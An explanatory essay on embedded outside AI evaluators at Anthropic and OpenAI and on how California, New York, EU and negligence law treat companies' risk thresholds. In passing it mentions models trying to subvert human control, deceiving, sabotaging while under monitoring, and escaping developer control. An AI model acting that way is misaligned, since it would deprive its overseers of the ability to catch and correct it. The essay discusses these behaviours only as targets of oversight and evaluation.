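In September 2026 leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but it cannot veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

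This is a considerable improvement on the earlier terms, which still applied to METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement. The review used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff likewise had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

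On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits on what it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence and must confirm some of what employees tell it |
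| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | It works within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

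Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager lowered an estimate the day before a release. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a document that shows it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

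Transluce's agreement would leave the public uninformed about exactly the models that only the company can observe. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. The committee can halt a release based on this evidence, although outsiders may never learn what it did.

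Other terms affect how independent the evaluators are. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. He thinks OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

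None of these evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, which works best when the claims are specific. An evaluator can test whether a monitoring system catches at least 95% of a defined set of sabotage attempts, but would struggle to falsify a claim that monitoring is "generally effective".

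Access also depends largely on the companies' willingness to grant it. GovAI notes that the February version of Anthropic's policy required an outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and the company had significantly redacted the model's report, so Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". The Long-Term Benefit Trust later gained the power to request a review, but Mowshowitz says it had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway because Anthropic had agreed to a review.

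### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state's attorney general a way to punish a company for breaking its own rules. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control.

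These figures determine which harms a company has to plan for, but they don't limit how likely those harms may be. Each company chooses its own thresholds in its published framework. In the toxin case, several hundred deaths would easily qualify as such a harm, but the attorney general would still have to show that the company had broken its framework, misled the public or failed in another duty, because the law doesn't forbid releasing a model above any particular level of risk.

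The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its limit just before a launch would have to explain the change, but could do so after the launch. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, though the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company would find it hard to claim that exemption if it announced that a model's risk was below the company's limit when its only internal estimate was above it.

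New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers and uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's own framework permitted. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

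The EU addresses acceptable risk more directly. Its AI Act classes some models as posing systemic risk, and their providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with it. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, or other suitable acceptance criteria, for each systemic risk and justify how it uses them to decide which risks are acceptable. It must include a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

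Of these laws, the EU's rules come closest to requiring a risk threshold, but a company can comply without stating a probability. The code requires tiers based on model capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. Unlike in California, the company has to justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale.

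| | Who sets the limit | Is breaking one's own policy punishable? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company | Yes, if it is the framework the company published under the law | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Yes, on the same condition, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and code | The company, which has to justify it to the AI Office | Not by itself, but it may show that the company broke the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

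The condition in the table matters because companies have started to put their legal commitments in a separate document from their better-known safety policies. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A company could therefore break a promise in its main safety policy without breaking the framework that California enforces. Critics should check which document contains the threshold before claiming that the company broke the law.

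The American fines are also small. In the earlier example, crossing a threshold meant a pause that cost $5 billion, 5,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The fine would change a company's decision only if the company cared about its reputation or feared being fined for many separate violations. In the EU, by contrast, a company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

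Legal penalties for breaking a framework also discourage companies from making it precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what would count as a violation in California remains legally unclear. A promise to keep a risk "acceptably low" gives a company's lawyers more room to argue than a numeric limit would. California could reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, so that companies could not avoid liability by promising less.

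### Whether meeting the threshold is a defence in court

Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53's main duties, so the victims of the toxin attack would have to rely on other law, most likely negligence. They would need to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The company would probably argue that the attackers were responsible. Courts have settled little about how these rules apply to frontier AI, but older cases suggest that a company can't defend itself simply by showing that it met its own threshold.

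In the best-known case, two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather forecasts that had persuaded others to take shelter. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

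An AI company therefore can't escape liability just because its competitors use similar thresholds. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but it can help or hurt a company's case. If one developer restricts detailed laboratory help to vetted users, a plaintiff can use this to show that the precaution was practical for others.

In a later case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company in the toxin case had a limit of 1 in 10,000 and estimated the chance of an attack at 0.8 in 10,000. If an attack would kill 300 people, and we value preventing each death at $10 million, the expected harm is 0.00008 × 300 × $10 million = $240,000. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $120,000. If it cost $50,000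 and the company left it out, the company would be negligent under Hand's test even though its estimated risk was below its limit.

Exceeding its risk threshold doesn't automatically make a company negligent either. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise, organisations would have a reason not to set high standards. To benefit from this exception, a company would have to persuade the court that its threshold was stricter than reasonable care required. A plaintiff could answer that the company itself had called the risk unacceptable.

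### How juries respond to companies that weigh risks

A written estimate can also affect how severely a jury punishes a company. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people who were badly burned when their car's fuel tank exploded. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer assumed 500 deaths a year in fuel-fed fires, valued each at $200,000, and divided the total by 41 million cars to get a cost of about $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

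In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors object to cost-benefit analysis itself. He asked almost 500 jury-eligible people to judge invented cases in which a car's design led to fatal burns. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and had decided against the change. Participants punished companies more heavily if the company had done this analysis. They also tended to award higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value leads a company to adopt more safety measures.

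Participants may have used the company's figure as a starting point for the award. They may also have thought it worse to let people die knowingly than through ignorance. The second view has some merit because a company that knows about a danger has a chance to prevent it. But a company that avoids finding out doesn't deserve better treatment than one that makes an honest estimate.

The experiments deserve some caution because participants judged short written cases about cars, without the full evidence or deliberation of a real trial. When Viscusi gave similar problems to judges, they were less prone to these mistakes. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research that included Viscusi's work, because Exxon, a party in the case, had partly funded it. That funding is a reason to want independent replications, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

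If jurors would respond to AI companies in the same way, staying below a numeric risk threshold would not be a reliable defence, exceeding it would help the plaintiffs, and having written it down at all might anger the jury. "The company decided that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 300 people was acceptable" would be a powerful sentence in a closing argument. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to write "low" instead of a number, or to have the estimate made under legal privilege so that plaintiffs can't obtain it.

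This incentive, along with the difficulty of estimating the risks, could explain some of the industry's reluctance to publish numbers. The incentive is also bad for safety, since engineers can't easily challenge an estimate that nobody wrote down. A law requiring every large developer to file its estimates and limits with a regulator would help, because no company would stand out for having done the calculation. Legislators could also restrict punitive damages for companies that make an honest estimate, disclose it to the regulator and act on it. Victims could still claim compensation for negligence, and juries could still punish a company that falsified or ignored its estimate.
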